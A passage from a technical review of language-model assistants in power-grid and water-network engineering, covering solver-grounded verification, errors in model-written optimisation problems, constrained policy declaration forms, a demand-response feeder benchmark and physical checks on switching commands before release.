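Rojas and colleagues turn these reasons into a design rule they call solver-grounded. Under this rule, a system reports a numerical result only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit verification. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the outcome, while the tools do the computation. A verification gate then tests the result against physical limits and compares every number in the model's report with the tool's output. If any test fails, the system has to report the failure instead of a number. A tool counts as trusted if its assumptions are explicit and engineers can check its output for convergence and consistency, but it can still be wrong.

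The table gives the main results of trying the approach on four tasks. The wind figures average two standard measures of error, so lower is better.

| Task | Models | Test data | Language model alone | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting wind power 48 hours ahead | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Records from 134 turbines over 245 days | Error of 241 to 1,072 kW, depending on model and prompt | 316 kW for a small neural network |
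| Scheduling vehicle charging | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 days at one charging site | 209 and 265 kWh undelivered | 27.8 kWh when either model used a solver |
| Power flow | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Four test networks, 40 variants of each | Line flows wrong by 2.3 to 98.8 MW on average | At most about 0.0025 MW with a solver |
| Repairing a network after a failure | GPT-4o | 39 scenarios on three test networks | 3 repaired | 17 repaired with a solver |

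Wind forecasting is the exception among the four because no solver can compute tomorrow's wind. The language models predicted the turbines' output directly from 14 days of measurements and were compared with a GRU, a small neural network for sequences. The best language-model result was slightly better than the GRU's at 3 hours (an error of 147 kW against 154), worse at 6 hours (244 against 204) and much better at 48 hours. But a different combination of model and prompt produced the best language-model result at each of these forecast lengths. Gemini with a bare request did best at 3 hours and worst of all at 48, so a utility would have needed to know in advance which combination to trust.

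The 48-hour win is also less impressive than it looks, because the winning prompt included wind speeds for the period to be predicted. These came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, whereas a real forecaster would have to use a wind forecast. One of the GRU's figures is suspect too, since its mean absolute error exceeds its root-mean-square error, which is impossible on the same data. The two values may have been swapped, in which case the average in the table would still be right.

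The charging task is a much cleaner comparison. Cars arrive and leave at known times, each needs a certain amount of energy, and the site can draw at most 50 kW. The optimisation minimises the cost of electricity plus a huge penalty for undelivered energy. Even the best schedule leaves an average of 27.8 kWh undelivered because some days are too busy for the site's limit. On its own, GPT-4o left 7.5 times as much undelivered, and Sonnet 4.6 left 9.5 times as much.

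GPT-4o's schedules peaked at 76.9 kW on average, well over the limit. Sonnet's peaked at 28 kW on average, so the site had plenty of unused capacity while cars left without a full charge. Rojas and colleagues write that Sonnet also exceeded the limit, presumably on individual days. Sonnet's schedules cost $62.84 a day, compared with $100.83 for the solver's, so anyone who compared costs alone would have chosen Sonnet's.

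When the models could call the solver, both reproduced its figures on all 20 days. The solver did the optimising, so the useful finding is that the models never spoiled the result by misreading the request, sending the wrong data or misreporting the answer. Each run took about 30 seconds instead of less than one, but the operator could describe the cars in ordinary words and ask what would happen if a charger failed.

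For the power-flow task, Rojas and colleagues randomly varied the loads and generator settings of well-known test networks so that the models could not rely on memorised solutions. Without a solver, GPT-5.5's voltages on the smallest network, with 14 nodes, were wrong by an average of 0.0015 pu. An error of that size can matter, because the ten-node line above missed its voltage floor by only 0.001 pu. On the 118-node network, the average voltage error was only 0.007 pu, but the line flows were wrong by an average of 99 MW and the power at a typical node was out of balance by 83 MW. A report that listed only voltages would therefore have looked plausible. The voltages probably stayed close because the input already states many generator voltages and the rest seldom stray far from 1.0.

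The repair task gives the weakest support for the design. On each network, one scenario was a normal case and the rest started with a fault or an abnormal setting. A repair counted only if the solver then found no violations. With access to the solver, GPT-4o repaired 8 of 13 scenarios on the 14-node network, 6 of 13 on the 30-node network and 3 of 13 on the 57-node network. It still cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237, so many of the failed repairs reduced violations without eliminating them. Without the solver, it cut the total only to 475.

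This comparison overstates the value of the solver itself, because the agent with tools could simulate a repair, check the result and try again for up to 50 rounds, while the model alone had one attempt. The 22 failures matter more to a designer, because a solver can show that a repair hasn't worked but the model still has to propose a better one. Rojas and colleagues did not run a conventional optimiser on the same cases to find out how many had a solution. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might well do better.

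Chowdhury and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 repeated feedback from a power flow as it chose where to place one to three small generators on a feeder. They report that this feedback significantly improved the model's performance. Their 40 cases used artificial feeders with 10 to 69 nodes and at most 2,278 possible placements. Ordinary code could run a power flow on every placement, so a designer would need another reason to use a language model for a problem of that size.

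### GridMind and Grid-Agent

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), unrelated to Shamseldein's Grid-Mind, describes an assistant for grid studies that leaves the physics to a solver. A planning agent reads the engineer's request and passes it to one of two specialist agents. One handles optimal power flow, and the other simulates the loss of each line in turn. Both call pandapower, an open-source power-flow package, and store its results in a shared record with fixed fields such as minimum voltage and total cost, so the second agent can read an exact value instead of a sentence written by the first.

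All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the optimal power flow on a 118-node network. Their answers differed more when they had to identify the five lines whose loss would do the most damage, which takes more judgement. Five models listed the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini listed a slightly different set and reported 165%. All six used the same power-flow software, so the difference must have come from the calculations each model requested or from how it read and ranked the results.

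One of the printed logs also shows that a "converged" status doesn't guarantee consistent results. The solver reported success on the 118-node network, but the summary listed 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868 MW of generation, a gap of about 374 MW. Jin and colleagues describe a validation step that should reject a mismatch thousands of times smaller, yet this result passed with a quality score of 7.2 out of 10. The gap is probably a bookkeeping error, because the log counts 53 generators where the network description has 54, and the missing one may be the generator that supplies whatever the others don't. The language model flagged the gap, listed possible causes and advised the user to check them. This was useful partly because the coded validation had not stopped the report, as it should have.

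Grid-Agent, the second design, gives the language model more responsibility. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a planning model receives a list of violations and writes its own plan to fix them, using switch operations, batteries and cuts in load. The prompt tells it to prefer switching and to cut load last. An executor applies the actions to a copy of the network, and a power-flow calculation determines their effect. A validator then accepts the plan, or restores the earlier state and requests a new one. A later section covers such checks before a real command.

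The test scenarios had up to 29 simultaneous violations. All six models used the same solver and validator. Four resolved every scenario, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resolved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. A good solver and validator can prevent a weak planner from making things worse, but they cannot make it succeed. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as superior to traditional methods, but their reported results compare language models only with one another, and they leave the comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

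Access to tools does not guarantee good operation. *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models* (Ravichandran, 2025) tested agents with and without tools on a simulated grid-operation benchmark. The agents struggled in steady operation and did better when they had to explore options. Ravichandran attributes this partly to poor integration with the tools, and limited computing power restricted the choice of models.

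### Water networks and process plants

Water networks and process plants seem to lack comparable tests with and without a solver, although solvers are just as established there. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management* describes EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's program, as the standard for modelling water distribution. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) adds that modern versions can use live SCADA data for calibration.

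*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the division of work between model and simulator. Its benchmark has three water networks and four process modules. The models write code that sets up each component in an existing simulator, and a hand-written version serves as the reference. The simulator calculates the pressures, so the benchmark tests whether models can prepare a simulation but not whether they could do the calculation themselves.

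The argument from physics also applies well to water networks, even without the measurements. Water flowing into a junction must equal water flowing out, and the pressure lost to friction in a pipe rises faster than the flow. In a commonly used engineering formula, the loss grows with the flow to the power 1.85, so doubling the flow multiplies the loss by about 3.6. A change at one pump shifts pressures throughout the network, so guessing a plausible value for each junction separately would fail for much the same reason as it did in the optimal power-flow tests.

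### Learned surrogates

A learned surrogate can replace the conventional solver for some steps while still keeping the calculation outside the language model. It is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that engineers train on many solved cases to estimate the solver's answer to a new one. It handles only numbers, and once trained it needs a single quick calculation instead of repeated iterations. Bernier and colleagues took their test cases from OPFData, a large collection of solved optimal power-flow problems that researchers can also use to train such surrogates. OPFData includes versions of each network with a component missing, which matter because a surrogate may do badly on layouts absent from its training data.

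Surrogates are most useful for narrowing down a large set of candidates. The twenty switches in section 2 allowed about a million layouts. A surrogate could rank them all, and the solver could then check the best hundred. The solver would catch any bad layout that the surrogate had ranked too highly, but a good layout ranked too low would never be checked. That risk is reasonable, given the time saved, if the planner only needs an acceptable layout. A surrogate would be unsuitable for the final check on the ten-node line, where an error of 0.001 pu could change the result, unless its own error were reliably much smaller than that.

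Where no solver exists, as with wind or customer demand, a learned model such as the GRU in the forecasting comparison is the normal tool. Its output still needs an error estimate from past data, since a forecast can't be checked by computing a residual.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

A solver solves the problem it is given, and in many designs the language model writes that problem. Suppose the utility wants the smallest load reduction that brings every node on the ten-node line up to 0.95 pu. The correct answer is about 4.5 kW at the last node, because cutting load there reduces the flow in all ten segments. If the model mistakenly applies the limit to the line's average voltage, which is already 0.964 pu, the solver recommends no reduction. It reports an optimal solution with no violated constraint, although the last two nodes are still below 0.95 pu.

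*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes such semantic errors, in which the program runs but misrepresents the request, from errors that show up as a crash or a failure to find a solution. Semantic errors are common. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), programs written by five fine-tuned models ended with the status "optimal" 458 times, and 166 of those answers (36.2%) were wrong. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes only 21 to 31% of failures to plain coding errors, the kind a model can fix from the solver's error messages. In the survey's most extreme example, the solver found solutions for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs in one group of problems, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct.

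These figures come from general optimisation problems such as production planning, and mostly from models that are no longer the strongest. Newer models still have the same difficulty. *OR-License* (2026) examined errors by eleven models in complete optimisation projects, and mistakes in implementing or delivering the program were the largest category for only two models. Fixed constraints accounted for 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors, while the objective and the treatment of uncertainty together accounted for 69% of Grok 4.6's. These percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so they don't show which model made more.

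A tester can look for a misplaced constraint by changing a number and checking whether the answer changes. If the tester raises the voltage floor on the ten-node line from 0.95 to 0.96 pu, the correct program recommends a larger reduction. The faulty one still recommends nothing, which shows that something is wrong. But if the tester chooses 0.97, the average is also below the floor, so the faulty program responds and passes the test.

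A method called ReLoop automates this kind of test. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that it raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model, which still left most of them wrong. *ORSMT* (2026) used formal logic to find 1,905 outputs with discrepancies, and in many of them the program allowed decisions that it should have excluded. ReLoop judged 1,109 of these outputs and passed 1,090. Formal comparison is stricter, but it needs a second statement of the problem, and if the same model wrote both, they may share a misunderstanding.

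Checking the final answer against a known one isn't enough either. *ORGEval* (2025) describes a car factory example in which the model adds a false limit of 40 vehicles. With the original data, the limit makes no difference and the answer is correct. When production capacity rises to 200, the right plan is to build 100 SUVs, but the faulty program still stops at 40. A similar error in a feeder planner could go unnoticed until the first heatwave if the planner was tested only on mild days.

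The choice of solver can also introduce a mistake. *OptArgus* (2026) warns that a program may send a nonlinear problem to a solver that accepts only linear ones, and that the software may then solve a simplified version without reporting it. Power engineers widely use a simplification of this type, the DC approximation, to estimate flows on large transmission networks. It treats every voltage as exactly nominal, so if a model chose it for the feeder, the results could never show a node below 0.95 pu.

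Some of these errors are easy to prevent by separating the data from the mathematics. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), the model first fills in a table that lists each number and its role, and code confirms that every value appears in the original text. On the feeder, the same code could compare the 0.95 pu floor and the 1.1 MW limit with the utility's records. But the table would not show that the model had applied the floor to an average. An independent power flow on the finished schedule would reveal that error because it would calculate the voltage at every node. It would not flag a schedule that cut off the household with the dialysis machine unless the check included that promise.

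Researchers are nevertheless asking models to write more of the optimisation problem. In *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, 2025), a model formulates unit commitment, the decision of which power stations to run and when. The formulation is repeatedly validated and repaired before an ordinary solver solves it. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 121 expert-written cases in which a model must adapt a standard optimal power flow problem to a request in words. Some requests change only the numbers, while others add constraints or alter the problem's structure.

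A utility could sensibly let the model supply the inputs to an optimisation problem but have people write the problem itself. For the charging agent that reproduced the solver's results on all 20 days, people had already written the problem, and the model supplied arrival and departure times, energy needs and power limits. It could have misread a departure time, and a car would then have left half charged, but it could not have omitted the site's power limit from the problem.

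## What the model may declare and how code carries it out

A policy declaration works like a form. Engineers decide which fields it has and what may go in each one, the language model fills it in, and the executor acts on the entries. A model planning the response to hour 17 could specify larger reductions for the heaviest users, but it couldn't open a switch, because the form has no field for that.

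### Designing the form

De Curtò and de Zarzà use a form with eight fields for their simulated feeder. The last column of the table lists checks that code can run before the executor starts. The checks on hierarchy depth and number of candidates come from the benchmark, and some of the others are illustrative examples.

| Field | What it controls | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which of four executors plans the reductions | The name is on the list |
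| Targeting rule | Which customers to ask, such as those with high load | The rule is on the list and leaves out protected customers |
| Hierarchy depth | How finely the hierarchical executor divides the feeder | Hierarchical mode comes with a division |
| Search branching | How many schedules the search executor compares | Search mode has at least two candidates |
| Replanning trigger | When the executor may revise its schedule | Predefined mode does not ask for revisions |
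| Intensity | How strongly to ask for reductions | The number is within the engineers' range |
| Message theme | How the request to customers is framed | The theme is on the approved list |
| Decision budget | How much planning effort is available | The budget fits the time left |

Code also has to check the fields against each other, because two entries can each be valid but contradict each other. For example, the model might choose "search" as the mode and set the number of candidates to 1, which leaves the search nothing to compare. Engineers have to find such combinations and write a rule for each. Eight fields make 28 pairs to consider, which is a good reason to keep the form short.

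The designer must also decide what the code does with a number outside its permitted range. The benchmark's code clips it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps a simulation running but could be dangerous on a real feeder. Suppose intensity runs from 0 to 1 and the model writes 40 for 40%. Clipping turns that into 1, the strongest request. Rejecting the declaration would be safer. The code could then let the model retry a limited number of times and, if it still fails, use a default policy or call an operator.

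The form should include a "cannot decide" option. The tests in the previous section showed that language models often answer questions without the necessary information, and a form that accepts only policies would require the model to give one even in those cases.

An example in the prompt can influence what the model declares. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a benchmark in which language models tune industrial controllers, found that the JSON example in the prompt measurably steered the solutions that the models proposed. If the sample declaration in a feeder planner's prompt uses "high load", the model may choose that rule because it appears in the sample. Engineers can test for this by changing the sample and checking whether the declarations change too.

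A field for the model's reasons is useful to anyone who later investigates a bad decision, as long as the executor never reads it. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) describes a communications system with this separation. The model returns a weight for each channel, an optional limit on total power and a sentence or two of reasoning. A numerical routine then computes how much power each channel gets, and the model has no access to the variable the routine adjusts.

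The form can be as short as the name of a routine. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), a user asks the system to fix voltage violations with capacitors, and the model passes the request to a coded optimiser. The optimiser chooses the locations, and its code excludes any node where the voltage is already too high, so the model can't omit that step.

### A valid form with the wrong contents

Software can force a model's output into the right format by allowing only tokens that fit it. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how much this helps with the contents by giving four open models 300 invented restaurant orders, with and without enforcement. With enforcement, every answer had a valid format. GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest of the four, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right, compared with 83.0% without enforcement, a difference small enough to be chance. Qwen3-30B got 30.7% right, and in 14.3%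 of all 300 cases it accepted an order that it should have refused or queried. For example, it accepted an order from a customer who wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries.

Those models are small or dated, and Li counts even a missing default size as an error, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would do in a control room. But a current model could easily make the same kind of error. If the utility's instructions are to ask every household on a branch except the one with the dialysis machine, a declaration that targets the whole branch is valid JSON but wrongly includes that household. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found the same gap in a wider test. Nearly all models could write valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% for text sources and 23.7% for audio. The audio figure matters for a utility that hopes to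 fill in the form from crews' phone calls.

Li recommends checking the contents against the business's catalogue and safety rules, and asking for clarification when a check fails instead of repairing the order automatically. For the feeder, the catalogue is the customer database. Code can look up each targeted household there and reject the declaration if any has a protected status, but this works only when someone has entered that status.

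### Numbers and sequences

Intensity is the riskiest field in the benchmark's form because the model chooses the number freely. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) describes a system for designing controllers in which a model proposes structures and a numerical optimiser sets the parameters. When the researchers removed the optimiser and let the model set the parameters, the pass rate on the harder systems fell drastically.

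*LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In its simulated vehicle-charging network, a language model adjusted the weights of competing objectives, and a separate learned controller did the rest. The full system did best on five of six measures, and a version with fixed weights beat it on the sixth. The more carefully the fixed weights were chosen, the more convincing this result is. Still, a model might well be better at setting weights, which express priorities, than at setting a controller's parameters, which have to suit the physics. For the feeder, a reasonable compromise is to let the model choose "light", "moderate" or "strong" and have code convert the word into a number that engineers have tested.

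A form also can't easily express a plan whose steps depend on what happens along the way, such as a switching sequence that changes if a breaker fails to close. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead writes short robot programs using only functions from a fixed list. Code converts each program into an automaton, a map of the states the program can reach and the steps between them. A model checker then tests every possible run against rules about the order of events and returns a counterexample if a run breaks a rule. After further training on programs that had passed, the language model was 30% more likely to write programs that followed the rules.

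Yang and colleagues also prove that verified plans can run one after another without a new check of the whole, which would save a lot of computation. But their theorem needs the further condition that the join between two plans doesn't break a rule. For example, one plan might end by connecting a branch to a neighbouring feeder, and the next might begin by connecting the same branch to its usual supply. Each may be safe alone, but together they would connect two supplies to each other. The method also checks logic rather than voltages, so a grid operator would still need to run a power flow calculation.

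### Hour 17 from state to outcome

The benchmark shows how a short declaration turns into a change in load. At hour 17, the uncontrolled feeder draws 1.644 MW, which is 544 kW over the cap, and its lowest voltage, 0.9344 pu, is below the floor. The model receives a summary with the hour, several measures of feeder stress, the forecast import, the previous lowest voltage and how well customers have complied recently. It does not receive the network data or the power-flow equations.

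In de Curtò and de Zarzà's worked example, the model declares search mode, high-load customers, four candidates and no replanning, as described in section 1. The choice of mode matters because the four executors work differently. The predefined executor allocates the reductions for all remaining hours once and keeps to that schedule. The sequential executor issues the requests for one step, observes how much customers reduce, and recalculates the rest. The hierarchical executor first divides the required reduction among the four branches, and may then divide each share among parts of the branch. The search executor compares complete schedules that differ in their target customers and the size of the reductions requested.

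After the executor has chosen the customers and the amounts, the language model's second task is to write a request of two or three sentences based on the theme, the hour and the size of the overload. Every targeted customer receives the same text. The simulated customers then decide whether to comply. Their starting probability of complying comes from a coded model of cooperation that includes their memory of past rounds and their fatigue. For 40% of the targeted customers, the language model also estimates how much the message changes their willingness, within limits of −0.30 and +0.30.

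De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, an earlier simulation, give the formula for this kind of response:

probability = starting probability + shift × (1 − resistance)

The code keeps the result between 0.02 and 0.98. A sceptical customer with a starting probability of 0.50, a resistance of 0.55 and a shift of +0.20 complies with probability 0.59. An idealist with a resistance of 0.15 and the same shift complies with probability 0.67. A random draw then determines whether each customer complies, and the power-flow code calculates the feeder's new import and voltages.

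The paper gives no figures for hour 17 after the requests, but in the five full runs with fixed search, customers delivered 53% of the reduction the executor requested. At that rate, removing all 544 kW would take requests for about 1,020 kW, or 62% of the feeder's total load at the time. A schedule whose requests add up to the needed reduction can therefore still leave the feeder overloaded.

The message to customers can bypass the rule that free text must not become a command, because customers may turn things off when they read it, even though no code acts on the text. The simulation limits this effect to 0.30, but nothing limits how strongly real customers respond. If a model wrote that a blackout was imminent, half the district might switch off at once and switch back on an hour later. Approved templates in which the model fills in only the time and the reason would remove most of this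 risk.

The earlier microgrid simulation compared messages based on a declared policy with messages that a model wrote freely. Near the end of the run, 33.3% of 30 simulated customers reduced their demand with the declared policy, compared with 27.0% with free messages and 28.0% with no messages. The difference between the first two is about two customers. The declared version also used a second model call, a critic that could require revisions, which may explain part of the difference.

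### The cost function and regret

De Curtò and de Zarzà score each simulated day with one number, J, where lower is better:

J = energy over the cap + 4000 × total voltage shortfall + 0.25 × curtailed energy

Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours and voltage shortfall in per unit (pu). If hour 17 passed without control, the overload would add 544 points to the penalty. The voltage at the worst node is 0.0156 pu too low, which would add another 62 points, or more if other low nodes also count. If customers cut exactly 544 kWh and this also fixed the voltage, the hour would add 136 points. Curtailment therefore lowers the penalty when it removes an overload, but any curtailment beyond what is necessary raises it.

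The weights reflect the benchmark's priorities, not a utility's actual costs. A voltage shortfall of 0.01 pu counts as much as 160 kWh of curtailed energy, and a real operator might value the two quite differently. In a larger set of 144 scenarios, halving or doubling the voltage and curtailment weights changed the best executor in at most 5 scenarios, although the executors did not replan with the new weights.

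Regret here is a policy's J minus the J of the best of the four fixed executors, so a policy with J = 1,550 has a regret of 273 if the best executor's J is 1,277. Regret can't show whether all four executors were poor, because it is measured only against them.

### When code chose and when the model chose

The main comparison covers five simulated days, each with different random conditions. All the policies faced the same load, sunshine and customers on a given day, and customers' random decisions used the same draws, so the differences in results come from the policies. When code fixed the executor, it also fixed the targeting rule and the message theme, and it set the intensity according to how stressed the feeder was. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, December 2024), still wrote the messages in every case.

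| What decides | Executor used | Mean J | Mean regret | Requested reduction delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Search | 1,277 | 0 | 53.3% |
| Code | Sequential | 1,550 | 272 | 54.2% |
| Code | Predefined | 1,571 | 294 | 54.0% |
| Model fills in the whole declaration | Sequential | 2,012 | 734 | 48.6% |
| Code | Hierarchical | 2,388 | 1,111 | 54.8% |
| Code with the model's bounded advice | Hierarchical | 2,388 | 1,111 | 54.8% |

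Fixed search was the best of the four executors on all five days. When the model filled in the whole declaration, it chose the sequential executor every time, and the result was 462 points worse than when code used the same executor. This difference remains statistically significant after correction for the 17 tests the researchers ran.

The same executor gave a worse result because the model had also set the other fields, including whom to target, how strongly to ask and how to frame the message. Customers delivered a smaller share of what they were asked for, which suggests that the requests were too large, went to the wrong people or had the wrong theme. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations, but a follow-up could easily do so by resetting one field at a time to its coded value.

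The model's total regret of 734 consists of 272 points for choosing sequential instead of search and 462 points, almost two thirds of the total, for other fields that look like details. The policy was poor, but the controller carried it out as declared. It targeted exactly the customers that the declaration called for, and a check that compared the declared executor with the one that ran would have passed on all five days.

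Bounded advice did even worse. In that arrangement, code calculates a score for each executor from the state of the feeder, the model may shift the scores by a limited amount, and code picks the executor with the highest score. On all five days, that was the hierarchical executor, the most costly of the four. Limiting the shifts protects against bad advice only if the coded scores are good. A run with all the shifts set to zero would show whether the coded scores or the model's shifts were at fault here.

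Search also looks somewhat better in the table than it should, because the search executor predicts costs with the same simplified power-flow equations that later produce the score. On a real feeder, the equations would differ from the network, and search was already the most sensitive of the four executors to errors in the load forecast. The benchmark has one feeder layout and invented customers, so the ranking of the executors might not hold on another network. A loss like the 462-point one is probably more likely to appear elsewhere, though its size may differ, because it doesn't depend on which executor is best.

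### Five models and the same twenty states

A single old model is a weak basis for judging language models as planners, so De Curtò and de Zarzà gave the same form to Llama and four other models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3). Each model filled in the form three times for each of 20 feeder states, which combined four levels of stress with five hours of the day. This produced 60 declarations per model and 300 in all.

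Every declaration had a valid format. Llama and Gemma each chose the same mode all 60 times, whether the feeder was idle or badly overloaded. DeepSeek chose sequential in 96.7% of cases, and its few exceptions had no measurable connection to the state. GLM used all four modes, and its choice showed some sign of depending on stress, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

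Only MiniMax clearly responded to the state. Search made up 11% of its declarations at the lowest stress and 67% at the highest. Even this result depends on the method of analysis, because a more conservative test over the 20 separate states gave p = 0.076, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

If search is the best mode every day, a model is right to declare it every time. But an engineer can get the same behaviour from one line of code, without the cost of a model or the risk that an update will change it. Choosing a mode by state helps only if the best mode varies, as it did in the larger set of scenarios. There, a simple rule based on whether search could meet the deadline did about as well as a trained selector.

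MiniMax's variety also doesn't prove that it chose well. De Curtò and de Zarzà did not run the 300 declarations on the feeder, so J is unknown for them. MiniMax's move towards search under stress looks promising because search did best in the five-day comparison, but only feeder runs with MiniMax in control could show an actual gain. Those runs would also have to include the other fields, where Llama lost most of its points.

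The researchers also tested the models' other two jobs. When asked to advise on shifts to the executors' coded scores within set limits, DeepSeek returned zero for every shift in 39 of 40 calls, so the coded scores alone would have decided almost every case. The other four models shifted the scores but stayed below the limit. The models agreed more when they estimated the outcomes of 48 combinations of customer and message. Four of the five ranked idealists as the most persuadable and pragmatists second, and all five ranked pragmatists above opportunists. The simulated customers therefore depend less on one model's quirks, but this agreement is not evidence of how real households behave.

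### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

The benchmark's executors follow the declared mode because engineers wrote them to. An alternative is to show the model its plan and trust it to follow that plan as it acts step by step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same four modes, three recent open models and four standard sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based simulation, software repairs, and two collections of web tasks.

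When the model acted freely after declaring a plan, a program checked that it had taken all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On the chores, the software repairs and one of the web collections, agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On the chores, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

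The exact percentages are uncertain. On 100 sampled runs, two people judging whether the agent had followed its plan agreed with each other only modestly more than expected by chance, and the program agreed with them about as well. Still, noise in the checking can't easily explain the steep decline with length.

Success rates give firmer evidence. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents completed 48.0% of the chores when they declared a plan and then acted freely. When deterministic code sent each task to an executor for the declared mode, the rate rose to 72.1%. When the researchers ignored the declared mode and used search every time, it reached 91.8%. Enforcing the declaration added 24.1 percentage points, and overriding it added another 19.7.

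Enforcement gave a higher success rate than free action in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task set. Using the best single mode for every task beat the model's own choices in eleven. Search has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it tries several plans and keeps the most promising one. Oota and colleagues therefore also gave three attempts to an agent that declared no plan, and search still did better by 12 to 38 percentage points on the chores.

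To test whether the models matched modes to tasks, they then shuffled each model's declarations among the tasks. A model that had declared search for 40% of tasks still had search for 40%, but for random ones. If the original declarations had suited their tasks, the shuffled ones should have done worse. They did about as well, so there was no sign that the declarations contained useful information about the individual task. Llama and Gemma's fixed answers on the feeder are an extreme case.

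A language model graded the written plans from 0 to 3, and the grades had almost no relation to whether the plans succeeded. On the chores, DeepSeek's sequential plans scored 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. For an operator reviewing a feeder policy, the quality of the writing may likewise be a poor guide to whether the policy will work.

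None of these tasks involves physical infrastructure, but the results favour coded executors even more strongly for a utility, because an unplanned switching operation can put a crew at risk. An agent in a simulated kitchen can often recover from a wrong step with little time lost.

### What the model could add

The poor choices may come partly from missing information. Llama was not given the information that search had done best on similar days. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose which of several models should handle each of 2,919 coding tasks. It scored 41.41 when given only the task and 47.74 when also given the candidates' past performance on each type of task. Perfect choices would have scored 57.00. Worked examples also helped in Oota and colleagues' tests, most of all on the chores. In one configuration, DeepSeek's success rate on the chores rose from 65.6% to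 81.2%, which was still below that of fixed search.

A feeder planner could receive the same kind of record, with the past J for each executor under similar conditions. Sonnet beat a fixed rule that used the same statistics, so a model may be able to make better use of them. But once a utility has collected these records, a short program can pick the executor with the best average, and the model would be worth using only if it beat that program.

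The benchmark also tested the model on a task that suits code. The state summary consisted of numbers and a few labels, and the right policy depended only on the numbers. The summary included no written material such as a crew note about a damaged transformer, a contract with an exemption or a letter about a dialysis machine. According to Section 2, the case for a language model is strongest with such material. The results are evidence against asking a model to fill in the whole form from a table of measurements, but they do not show whether a model can usefully read notes, contracts and letters.

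That suggests a different form for the feeder. Code would choose the executor and set the intensity, since fixed search with coded settings did better than Llama's complete declarations. The model would read the notes, letters and contracts, and declare only which customers to leave out, for how long, and which document gives the reason. Before accepting an exclusion, code would check that the customer and the document exist and that the quoted words appear in the document. It would also reject a list so long that the remaining customers could not provide the reduction needed.

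A fair test would add such documents to the benchmark and compare this form with fixed search that has no access to the documents and with fixed search that uses exclusions a clerk typed in. The score would need a heavy penalty for cutting off a protected household, because J currently counts a kilowatt-hour taken from the dialysis patient the same as one taken from an empty office.

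## Checking a command's physical effect before release

Suppose a planner issues the command "open the first switch on branch 3" on the example feeder. The command has the right format, and the switch exists and is closed, so the command passes a format check. But each of the four branches has only one connection to the substation, so opening that switch would leave ten customers without power. Engineers call the cut-off part an island. Finding an island requires a map of the network, which a format check doesn't have. With the map, a program can start at the substation, follow every closed switch and list the customers it never reaches.

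The same command can be safe at one hour and dangerous at another, so the code has to work out what the command would do now and can't just check it against a list of forbidden commands. Moving a branch to a neighbouring feeder, for example, may be harmless at 03:00 but overload that feeder at 17:00.

### From measurement to release

The physical check first takes a snapshot of the network's switch positions, loads, generation and equipment limits. It should stop if the measurements are too old. It then applies the command to the snapshot and runs a power flow to predict the resulting state.

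Next, the code compares that state with every limit it has been given. On the feeder, the import must not exceed 1.1 MW, no voltage may fall below 0.95 pu, and no customer may lose supply by accident. If every test passes, the code releases the command. Otherwise it blocks the command, records which limits the command would have broken, and passes the case to an operator or the fallback controller. If the planner is allowed another attempt, a specific reason such as "branch 3 loses supply" is much more useful than a bare refusal.

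At hour 17, the feeder is already outside its limits, so a strict check can reject a command that would help. For example, lowering the import from 1.644 MW to 1.2 MW would still leave the predicted import above the 1.1 MW limit. The designer can make an exception for commands that reduce one violation without worsening another, or have the executor submit all its reductions as a single command.

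The code can also scale back some commands instead of refusing them. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) simulates a market in which households trade electricity over a 33-node feeder. If the power they propose to feed in would break a voltage or line limit, the code reduces every household's export by the same factor, using binary search to find the smallest sufficient cut. Scaling works for quantities of power, since 80% of an export is still a sensible command, but not for switches, which are either open or closed.

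Published grid agents vary in how fully they check a command's physical effect before release. In a comparison by Rojas and colleagues, Grid-Agent has a partial check, X-GridAgent has an implicit one, and PowerGraph-LLM has none.

### The release rule and its guarantee

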